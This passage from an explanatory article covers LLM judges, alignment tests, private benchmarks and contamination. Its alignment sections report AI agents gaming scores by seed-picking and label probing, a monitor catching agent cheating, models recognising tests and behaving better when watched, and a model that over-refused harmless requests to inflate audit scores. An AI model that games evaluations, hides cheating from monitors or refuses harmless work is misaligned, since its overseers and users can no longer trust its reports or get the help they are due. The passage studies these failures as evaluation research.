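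They then used SeekJudge and two rival judges to train agents. They also recorded the results of the benchmark's own rule-based checks for every training attempt, so this was a test of old cases with a new judge. The table gives the changes over 75 training steps, in percentage points.

| Training judge | Rise in pass rate, training judge | Rise in pass rate, rule-based checks | Unconfirmed rise |
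|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Judged by CUAJudge's score alone, its training run would have looked like the best of the three. The comparison favours SeekJudge, though, because before training, Wan and colleagues had fitted its statistical model to about 1,000 attempts labelled by the same rule-based checks. Some information from the reporting judge had therefore already reached the training judge. When they repeated one experiment with a version that had not used those attempts, the trained agent's success rate on test tasks was 36.5% instead of 38.8%, still above the 30.4% of an agent trained directly on the rule-based checks.

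### Errors that judges share

Two judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes, in which case the second confirms the errors of the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens when judges choose the better of two answers. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined votes carry about as much information as

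$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges built from five small open models, ρ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5.

The more accurate judges were less independent of each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. If two judges each err 8% of the time with that correlation, the second is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong. Using judges from different companies did not help much, because the leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate.

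Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a separate kind of scoring system, and found that the two made errors in the same places. Both may apply criteria too literally or award top marks too rarely, but the data were not enough to identify the cause.

A second judge is still useful despite this serious objection. The correlations come from ordinary answers, whereas an optimiser searches for its training judge's errors, and some of those will be peculiar to that judge. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges from other companies detected the overfitting. If the training judge's score rises while the reporting judge's falls, the team has good reason to suspect a problem. A rise in both scores is weaker evidence of real improvement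 than it appears, because the two judges may share some errors.

Adding judges also doesn't add cases. In one comparison, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. The difference between the two systems was statistically significant when the votes were treated as 1,000 independent results, but not when each pair was counted once. Depending on the type of question, up to 28% of such comparisons falsely appeared significant in this way.

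### Checking judges against people

Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted labels to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. A team can use such labels to correct the reported score as well. Suppose the reporting judge scores *n* cases, giving each a verdict *j* of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A person who hasn't seen these verdicts then labels a random sample *A* of *m* cases in the same way, giving verdicts *h*. The corrected pass rate is

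$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} j_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in A} (h_i - j_i)$$

Suppose the judge passes 85 of the 100 sealed contracts. A lawyer reviews 40 of the 100, rejects six that the judge passed and passes one that it rejected. The correction is −5/40, or −12.5 points, which lowers the pass rate to 72.5%. The correction has a standard error of about 6 points, so 40 reviews can reveal a large bias in the judge but not a slight one.

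The lawyer should review answers from the final version of the agent. A judge that was 95% accurate on the starting version may be much less accurate on the final one, because optimisation favours answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

Sending the lawyer only the cases on which two judges disagree saves time but misses the errors that both judges share, so the sample also has to include cases on which they agree. Wan and colleagues used only disagreements, 71 attempts on which a language model and a rule-based check had reached opposite verdicts. A person who didn't know which verdict was which sided with the language model on 48 of them, so a rise that rule-based checks don't confirm is not always false.

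Human labels contain errors too. An independent expert judged the 278 attempts in one of Wan and colleagues' benchmarks and agreed with only 80.9% of the final labels. Those labels had been checked more than the expert's verdicts. One annotator had labelled every attempt twice, and two people had reviewed 51 labels flagged by an AI audit, correcting 12 and discarding seven cases on which they could not agree.

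## Alignment tests: training on them or holding them back

Alignment tests measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than what it can do. One such test might place a model in a simulated office where lying would help it finish a task, and record whether it lies. If it does, the developer can train the model on such scenarios until it stops. Or the developer can discard the model, train a new one differently, and use the test only to accept or reject the result. Either way, the developer ends up with a model that passes, but passing is much weaker evidence that the model behaves as intended if it was trained on the test.

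### One test, used in two ways

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that really has the intended aims, and only 10% of the ideas work. The developer's test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, each trained with an idea picked at random, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 would pass. If the developer trains one model after another and keeps the first that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

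Now suppose the developer adds a penalty during training for failing the test, and a small change to the weights can make any failing model pass without changing its aims. Training will probably make that small change before it changes the model's aims. All 1,000 models would then pass, but only 100 would be aligned, so passing would leave the probability that a model is aligned at about 10%, where it started.

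Bayes' rule gives both results:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

Suppose the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before testing. If an aligned model is nine times as likely as a misaligned one to pass a held-out test, a pass makes the odds even. If developers train on the test until every model passes, a pass leaves the odds at 1 to 9, because aligned and misaligned models are then equally likely to pass.

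A second test that is also right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the first test's, would pass 81 of the 90 remaining aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. That would raise the probability that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%. If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, all 180 models pass again and the probability stays at 50%. Most pairs of tests probably fall in between. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.56 among leading judge models. At that correlation, the second test would raise the probability only to about 61%.

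The example may overestimate both how often ideas work and how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. Passing seven such tests with independent errors would raise it to about 56%, but that many independent tests would be hard to get.

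### When repeated attempts are harmless

In the example, testing one model after another does not make the alignment test less reliable, although keeping the best-scoring of many candidates does inflate that candidate's score. Each new model is a random pick from the list, so the tenth is no more likely than the first to pass despite being misaligned. Even if the developer rejected fifty models, the one that finally passed would still have a 50% probability of being aligned.

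This changes as soon as earlier results influence the next attempt. A developer who adjusts a rejected model slightly and tests it again is searching for models that pass, which is a slow form of training on the test. Choosing new ideas because they resemble ones that scored well has a milder version of the same effect, the adaptive overfitting described earlier. Re-running the test on the same model can also let a misaligned model through. If it passes one run in ten by chance, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

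The calculation also assumes the developer knows that 10% of the ideas work. Suppose instead that either 20% of them work or none do, with equal probability. If the first model tested passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. But ten failures in a row would suggest that none of the ideas work, and if the eleventh model then passed, the probability that it was aligned would be only about 19%. The ideas on a real list probably share assumptions, because people in one research community thought of them, so a long run of failures should lower confidence in the next model that passes.

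Developers usually study their results and try to improve on them rather than picking ideas at random, so their work falls somewhere between the two cases. The Kaggle competitions suggest that choosing by score often does less harm than people might fear, but they measured skill at a task, and a model could not pass by hiding its aims.

### The case for training on a test

Developers cannot hold back every alignment test, because ordinary training already includes rough equivalents of many of them, such as rewards for honest answers and for refusing harmful requests. For each further test, developers have to decide whether it would be more useful as a training signal or as a held-out check.

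Training on a test makes it a worse test, but it may also produce more aligned models. The formula above accounts for both effects. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made every model pass, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% when the developer holds the test back. If the share rose only to 30%, training on the test would give a better result than holding it back only if the test could still help distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. For example, if 90% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones passed after training, the chance would be 56%.

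Training on a test is most likely to help early on, while the model is too weak to fake its answers and its aims are still forming. By the end of training, a capable model may be able to fool the test whether or not the developer trained on it, so holding it back would have preserved little. Cost also matters, since the developer in the example discards between four and five models on average for each one it keeps. A company that can afford only one large training run will probably deploy the result, so it should care most about the share of models that come out aligned.

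Some alignment tests would do harm if used for training. For example, rewarding models for rarely confessing to mistakes would favour a deceptive model that confesses to none over a mostly honest model with small faults that confesses to some.

Developers can also run their tests on cheap trial models to decide which training ideas to drop, then use the rest in the expensive run. This should work better than picking ideas at random. But because the remaining ideas were chosen for doing well on those tests, the developer needs a different test for the final model.

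Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about how much training on a test changes a model's aims rather than only the behaviour the test measures. This is an empirical question, but a developer who trains on every available test has no good way to answer it.

### Holding back whole requirements

A developer with many tests can train on some and hold back the rest. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) work out what this could prove. They divide what a developer wants into many separate requirements, each with its own cases, measure of loss and threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive like a person on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. Smoother routine driving can't make up for extra crashes, as it could with a single average score, because a model gets no credit for beating a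 threshold.

The "mis-alignment gap" is a model's average violation over all requirements minus its average violation over the ones used in training. For each requirement, the violation is (*r* − τ)² if the model's average loss *r* exceeds the threshold τ, and zero otherwise, with *r* and τ both on a scale from 0 to 1. A large gap means the training requirements make the model look better than it is. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also meets its training requirements.

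For a model fixed in advance, the simplest method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse estimates the gap to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

$$N = \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

new requirements, with about 1/ε cases for each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is about 3,500 new requirements. Even this margin is loose, since a model that missed every threshold by 0.3 would have an average violation of only 0.09. The bound covers the worst case and smaller numbers may often be enough, but it shows how little one or two withheld tests can guarantee. The developer must also draw the new requirements at random from the same family, so the result doesn't cover a requirement that nobody thought to include.

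### Recovering 97% of a performance gap

In two 2026 studies connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme, AI agents did the research themselves. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A strong model had to learn a task using only a much weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

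$$\frac{a - w}{s - w}$$

where *w* is the weak model's performance, *s* is what the strong model achieves after training on correct labels, and *a* is what it achieves with the method under test.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

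The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server and receive a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, and the agents exploited it. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out the labels of the five items they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Only very strict submission limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, prevented such tricks.

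On two other tasks, agents found ways to do without the weak model. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and agents could check code by running it. Methods that exploited such patterns also did well on test problems from a different source or difficulty level, presumably because the patterns held there too. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

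The researchers then applied two of the methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. These figures are better evidence than the 97% because the agents had not developed the methods on these tasks.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the full study identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the trial did not test the method behind the headline figure. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting judgements from the larger model was too simple. The method may also depend on features of the small models and the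 dataset the agents used to develop it.

### Ten alignment failures and three outside checks

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train models directly against alignment tests. The tests covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method they proposed could train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

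The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. They knew the benchmarks' names but never received test items. On each benchmark, a method was scored by the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that it closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. A monitor read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A separate program did the scoring. The operating system also blocked the agents from accessing the files of one additional benchmark for each failure.

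The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they targeted, according to Anthropic. The researchers then made three outside checks:

- **Withheld benchmark.** For all ten failures, the method with the highest score on the targeted benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld one.
- **Multi-turn audits.** In Petri, an open-source tool, one language model invents scenarios and holds a conversation with the model under test. A judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.
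- **Larger models.** The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, so it was a validation set for that choice, and the Petri audits were the final test.

Another experiment shows that the results depended heavily on using several benchmarks. When agents targeted a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three teams that each targeted a single jailbreak benchmark had similar results, with an average change close to zero on the tests they had not targeted. Models trained on one test mostly learned to pass that test, which supports holding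 tests back. However, the improvements from training on several different tests did carry over to others, which supports using alignment tests for training.

More optimisation did not always bring more of this benefit. For two failures, the researchers ranked the methods by their scores on the targeted benchmarks and audited four from different ranks:

| Method's rank on the targeted benchmarks | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
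|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audits came from reaching the middle of the ranking. This result is only suggestive because there were just four methods for each failure, but a team that looked only at its benchmark scores would have overestimated the value of the later work.

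The checks provide good evidence that the methods changed the named behaviours beyond the tests the agents had targeted, but weaker evidence that the models became aligned in the broader sense of the earlier example. The auditors looked for the same kinds of behaviour as the benchmarks, and for some failures the withheld benchmark was close to the targeted ones. For power seeking, it consisted of other games from a benchmark the agents had targeted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so its blind spots could have affected every audit. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks, and they did not study failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

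The check for lost abilities was also coarse. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With samples of 200 prompts, these drops were too small to trigger a rejection.

A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

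Chen and colleagues also optimised against Petri itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best result closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the same kind of audit had guided the search, the 65% result needs to be confirmed with another test.

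A run on a 32-billion-parameter model shows how optimizing for an audit score can go wrong. The highest-scoring version scored 48, more than double the score of the best acceptable version, but it refused too many harmless requests. Of 73 rejected versions, 69 failed for this reason. The researchers had expected this shortcut and measured refusals from the start, but they could have missed a side effect they had not expected.

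### What Anthropic says about its own training

In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated that it had not trained the model on any of the data or specific scenarios from its alignment testing. All the public test sets it used contained canary strings, and it did not build close copies of those sets for training. Many of the other scenarios were new in every run, so there were fewer fixed items to leak.

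The separation was looser for behaviours than for test items. Anthropic trained on other model-generated examples about behaviours such as sycophancy, but not on examples of the most serious behaviours it tests for, such as sabotaging research or government decisions. In the terms used above, sycophancy was a training requirement with new test cases, and sabotage was a withheld requirement. A good result on sabotage is therefore stronger evidence that the training generalised than a good result on sycophancy.

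Keeping test items out of training data is harder than it sounds. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, with access to internal documents, and published the model's criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one criticism was that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. If those evaluations included alignment tests, results on those tests would be less reliable.

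A developer can adapt a model to its tests even if it keeps every test out of the training data. If a company retrains a model until its best testers can no longer provoke bad behaviour, their verdicts guide the training even when they invent new scenarios each time. The final model may still behave badly in ways these testers can't detect.

### Models that recognise a test

Even if a model has never encountered the scenarios in a sealed alignment test, it may notice that they look artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. A sealed set of contracts usually does not have this problem. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that this is especially concerning if the model infers that it will be released only if it appears safe.

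Suppose that half of the misaligned models in the first example recognise any alignment test and behave well during it. Of the 900 misaligned models, 495 would now pass instead of 90, and a model that passes would have only a 15% chance of being aligned. A second test would not help, even if its other errors were independent, because the same 450 models would recognise it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations on current models. Ivanov writes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that the outside testers at Apollo Research cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as a reason they could not properly assess its alignment.

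Later models may recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests. In 43% of the audit conversations, a judge model concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to discount its good results. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

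Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.6's ability to recognise tests the biggest challenge in assessing its alignment. The company made scenarios more realistic, partly by basing some on real uses of the model inside the company and by filtering out implausible messages. It also altered the model's internal activity to suppress signs that the model believed it was being tested, and ran most of its important evaluations with and without this change. If a model behaves worse when this belief is suppressed, its ordinary test results are too favourable. Similar behaviour in both conditions is reassuring only if the method removed the belief.

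## How test sets are kept private

A company that sets aside 100 of its own contracts as a test set has to hide them only from its own engineers and programs. The owners of a public benchmark have to hide their questions from every company that wants a high score, even though those companies often run the tested models on their own servers. Benchmark owners must also give outsiders some reason to trust scores on questions that outsiders can't read.

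### A test used once and then published

The sealed problem set for First Proof, a mathematics test run by university researchers, went from writing to publication in about three months. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues asked mathematicians for problems they had solved but never published, with proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. They also agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless the service offered zero data retention, a promise not to store what users send.

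The contributors then tried the candidate problems on several leading models with zero data retention. The organisers dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. They left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available with zero data retention.

For the real test, the organisers ran four systems themselves. They started a new cloud machine for each system, copied the system's code and the ten problems onto it, and stopped the machine within 24 hours. Thirty experts refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Nine days after the last run, the organisers published the problems, the human and AI proofs, the referee reports and the systems' logs. At least one system had produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems.

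A set that organisers use only once doesn't have to stay secret for long. The systems sent the problems to commercial models during the test, but a stored copy couldn't help anyone once the test was over. However, organisers have to pay for new problems and expert referees for every batch. Scores from different batches are also hard to compare, because one batch may be harder than another. The trial models had solved none of the ten problems, so the results probably understate how well similar models would do on unfiltered problems.

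### Three levels of access at ARC Prize

Most benchmarks reuse their questions, so their owners have to control access for years. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks that anyone can download, plus 120 "semi-private" and 120 private tasks.

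Competition entrants submit a program, which runs on the hidden tasks without internet access for up to 12 hours. During the competition they see their scores on the semi-private tasks, but scores on the private tasks decide the final ranking. To test commercial models, however, the ARC Prize Foundation must send the semi-private tasks to the companies that host those models. ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some of these tasks may leak over time. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes only the private set as "theoretically free from leakage".

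ARC Prize also limits what developers can learn from repeated testing. It bases each published score on a single run, tells companies not to expect cycles of testing and improvement, and gives sponsors no access to hidden tasks. It turns off web search because a query could copy a task onto the web. It publishes each result within 30 days of the model's release, and companies can't block publication.

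Without such rules, a company can exploit a hidden test by trying many versions of a model. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and published only the strongest. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high. ARC Prize's publication rule makes this harder, but it sets no deadline for a model that a company never releases.

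To detect overfitting, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new submission's score only if the two scores differ by no more than 3 percentage points. This limit is strict for sets of 120 tasks. If both sets were random samples of equally hard tasks, a solver with a true success rate of 75% would have a standard error of about 4 points on each, and its two scores would differ by more than 3 points over half the time. The check also can't detect a leak that raises both scores equally.

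ARC Prize also protects its benchmark by releasing a new version roughly once a year. A test can also stop being useful when systems score too highly on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the results released on 4 December. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and the competition format has now ended.

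### What the owner of a hosted model receives

Encryption protects a test question while it travels to the server of the company hosting the model, but the server has to decrypt the question before the model can process it. The company could then store it, either on purpose or in a routine error log. The tester doesn't send the reference answer, but the company may be able to work it out. A person can solve an ARC puzzle by hand, and for a mathematics problem the company can run a strong model many times and keep the most common answer.

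Zero data retention reduces this risk, and ARC Prize requires it from every provider it tests. But it is a contractual promise, and the tester usually can't check that the provider deleted the data. The requirement also excludes some models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention.

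Requiring zero data retention can change the system under test. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that combines several commercial models. It scored 76.1% on the public tasks at $19.69 per task, and 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task. Land attributes part of the difference to zero data retention, which affected the part of the solver that writes and runs code. The semi-private score therefore applies to a somewhat weaker system than the one Land normally uses.

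Secure hardware could replace some of this trust. Some processors encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and issue a signed record of the software they have loaded. A tester could check that record before sending questions, and the developer would not have to hand over the model. The tester would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the software. The hardware also can't stop a developer from learning from the scores, or remove questions that the model learned in training.

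A tester that runs the model itself doesn't have to send out the questions. The US standards institute NIST has long tested face recognition this way, as Truong and colleagues describe. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that it often keeps secret even after the test. NIST's new programme for blind testing of AI models works on the same principle. The developer of a leading language model would have to trust NIST with the model's weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

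### Questions that are new to the model

Some benchmarks also generate new questions for each run, for example by filling a template with random values. In the contract example, a program could write supply agreements with different renewal periods and hide the renewal term in a different annex each time. A company that stored those agreements would gain little from the exact text, but it could still work out the template and train on thousands of similar agreements. One run might also be harder than another by chance, so the tester should give every model the same generated questions.

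Another approach uses only questions written after the model's training data ends. In an early test cited by Truong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. LiveBench, a benchmark that draws on recent sources, replaces tasks every month. The protection weakens with each new model, because the new model's training data may include last year's questions and their published answers. An agent with web access can find those answers before a model is trained on them.

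A test set made of unsolved problems has no answers to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People and AI systems have since solved 17. Epoch AI lists every known solution and notes that, as of 29 October, all of them came after the published knowledge cutoff of every model it had evaluated.

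This design needs a reliable way to check an answer that nobody knows in advance. Lean provides one for mathematics, but contract review has nothing comparable. Each solved problem also becomes less useful for testing later models.

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the public can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public practice set and hidden final set, run offline | Practice tasks and scores | Practice tasks and scores | The organiser needs a copy of the whole system |
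| Partly exposed set for hosted models | Practice tasks, plus hidden questions during the test | Practice tasks and scores | The host may keep the questions |
| Hidden set run by an outside body on its own machines | Scores and a description of the test | Scores and a description of the test | Everyone has to trust that body |
| Questions generated for each run | Past questions, and perhaps the template | Often the same | Developers can train on the template |
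| Questions newer than the training data | Questions once the tester publishes them | The same | The questions soon become old |

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

These arrangements fail if the organisation that controls the questions gives them to a company it tests. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded it and commissioned 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing this. Epoch asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December.

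OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath. *bruce's shortform*, a forum post, notes that the version of the benchmark's paper dated 20 December thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not explain until January 2025, after a public dispute, that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to their solutions. It also acknowledged then that many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the arrangement.

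In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, Epoch referred to a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath problems. A commenter urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, argued that a ban on training would not be enough, because OpenAI could still use the problems as a development set to check which of its methods worked. OpenAI staff denied that the problems had guided the development of o3 in any way.

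When the dispute began, Epoch was still preparing its safeguard, a held-out set of 50 problems whose statements OpenAI would receive without the solutions. By the time Epoch published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* in 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch had shared neither for the other 20.

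The held-out problems make it possible to check OpenAI's own models. The Tier 4 figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro results and found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. The results make large-scale memorization unlikely but don't rule out a smaller advantage. The easier tiers have only 53 held-out problems, so the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −5 to +25 points.

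In Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the problems that the company couldn't see. Access to solutions shouldn't lower a score, so the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a benefit from access on the other problems. Scores from other companies' models on the same two groups would help test this. If those models did better on the held-out problems by an even wider margin, OpenAI's access probably helped its models.

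### Errors that outsiders cannot find

Secrecy also made errors in FrontierMath harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June. It fixed 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Companies had been comparing their models on the faulty version for more than a year.

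Outsiders might have noticed the errors sooner if they had been able to read the problems, but making a test set public doesn't guarantee that. SWE-bench Verified was public from the start, and 18 months passed before OpenAI reported how many of its tests rejected correct solutions. Publishing a random sample would be a compromise. If Epoch had published 12 problems chosen at random from the original 350, about five would have contained errors, enough to alert any reader who could check mathematics this difficult.

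Outsiders can't reproduce a private score or run their own experiments on the same questions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) used the 400 public evaluation tasks of an earlier ARC benchmark because the semi-private test was not open to such experiments. The researchers chose their settings and reported their results on the same 400 tasks, and they warn that scores on unseen tasks may be lower.

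Keeping the questions and answers private also makes it hard to judge what a high score means. Three systems solved the second First Proof problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem, and some copied the proof's labels without citing it. Readers can tell that this was closer to translation than discovery because the organisers published everything. On a FrontierMath problem, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have avoided much of the intended work by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about, but the public has to rely on Epoch's account of this.

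Readers also have to trust the motives of a private test set's owner. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and ranks their models on its private SEAL leaderboards. Truong and colleagues warn that the data Scale sells may resemble the test tasks, which would favour its clients even if no test question leaked.

According to the description of a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, "contamination becomes impossible by design" when benchmarks are never released and are continuously refreshed. This is true only if no developer ever receives the questions, but a developer usually receives them when its model runs on its own servers. Keeping benchmarks private and refreshing them also doesn't address wrong answers.

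### Private questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content consists of the questions, the answers and the rules for scoring and combining results. The design is an account of what the test should measure, with evidence that the scores measure it.

Truong and colleagues base their approach on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests need stricter secrecy, because the company that hosts a model receives every question in full, whereas a student remembers only a few. They therefore recommend replacing questions regularly.

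A public design would help buyers decide whether a test is relevant to them, but it would not have exposed the errors in FrontierMath, which were in the content. There is also a good case for publishing the scoring rules, although Truong and colleagues count these as content and argue that developers can exploit a known rule, such as Chatbot Arena's ranking formula. Faulty scoring is a common cause of misleading results, and outsiders cannot find the fault if the rules are secret. Independent reviewers with full access could check the questions and rules while the test is in use, and the owner could publish both after retiring it.

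### Random tests as an incentive to train broadly

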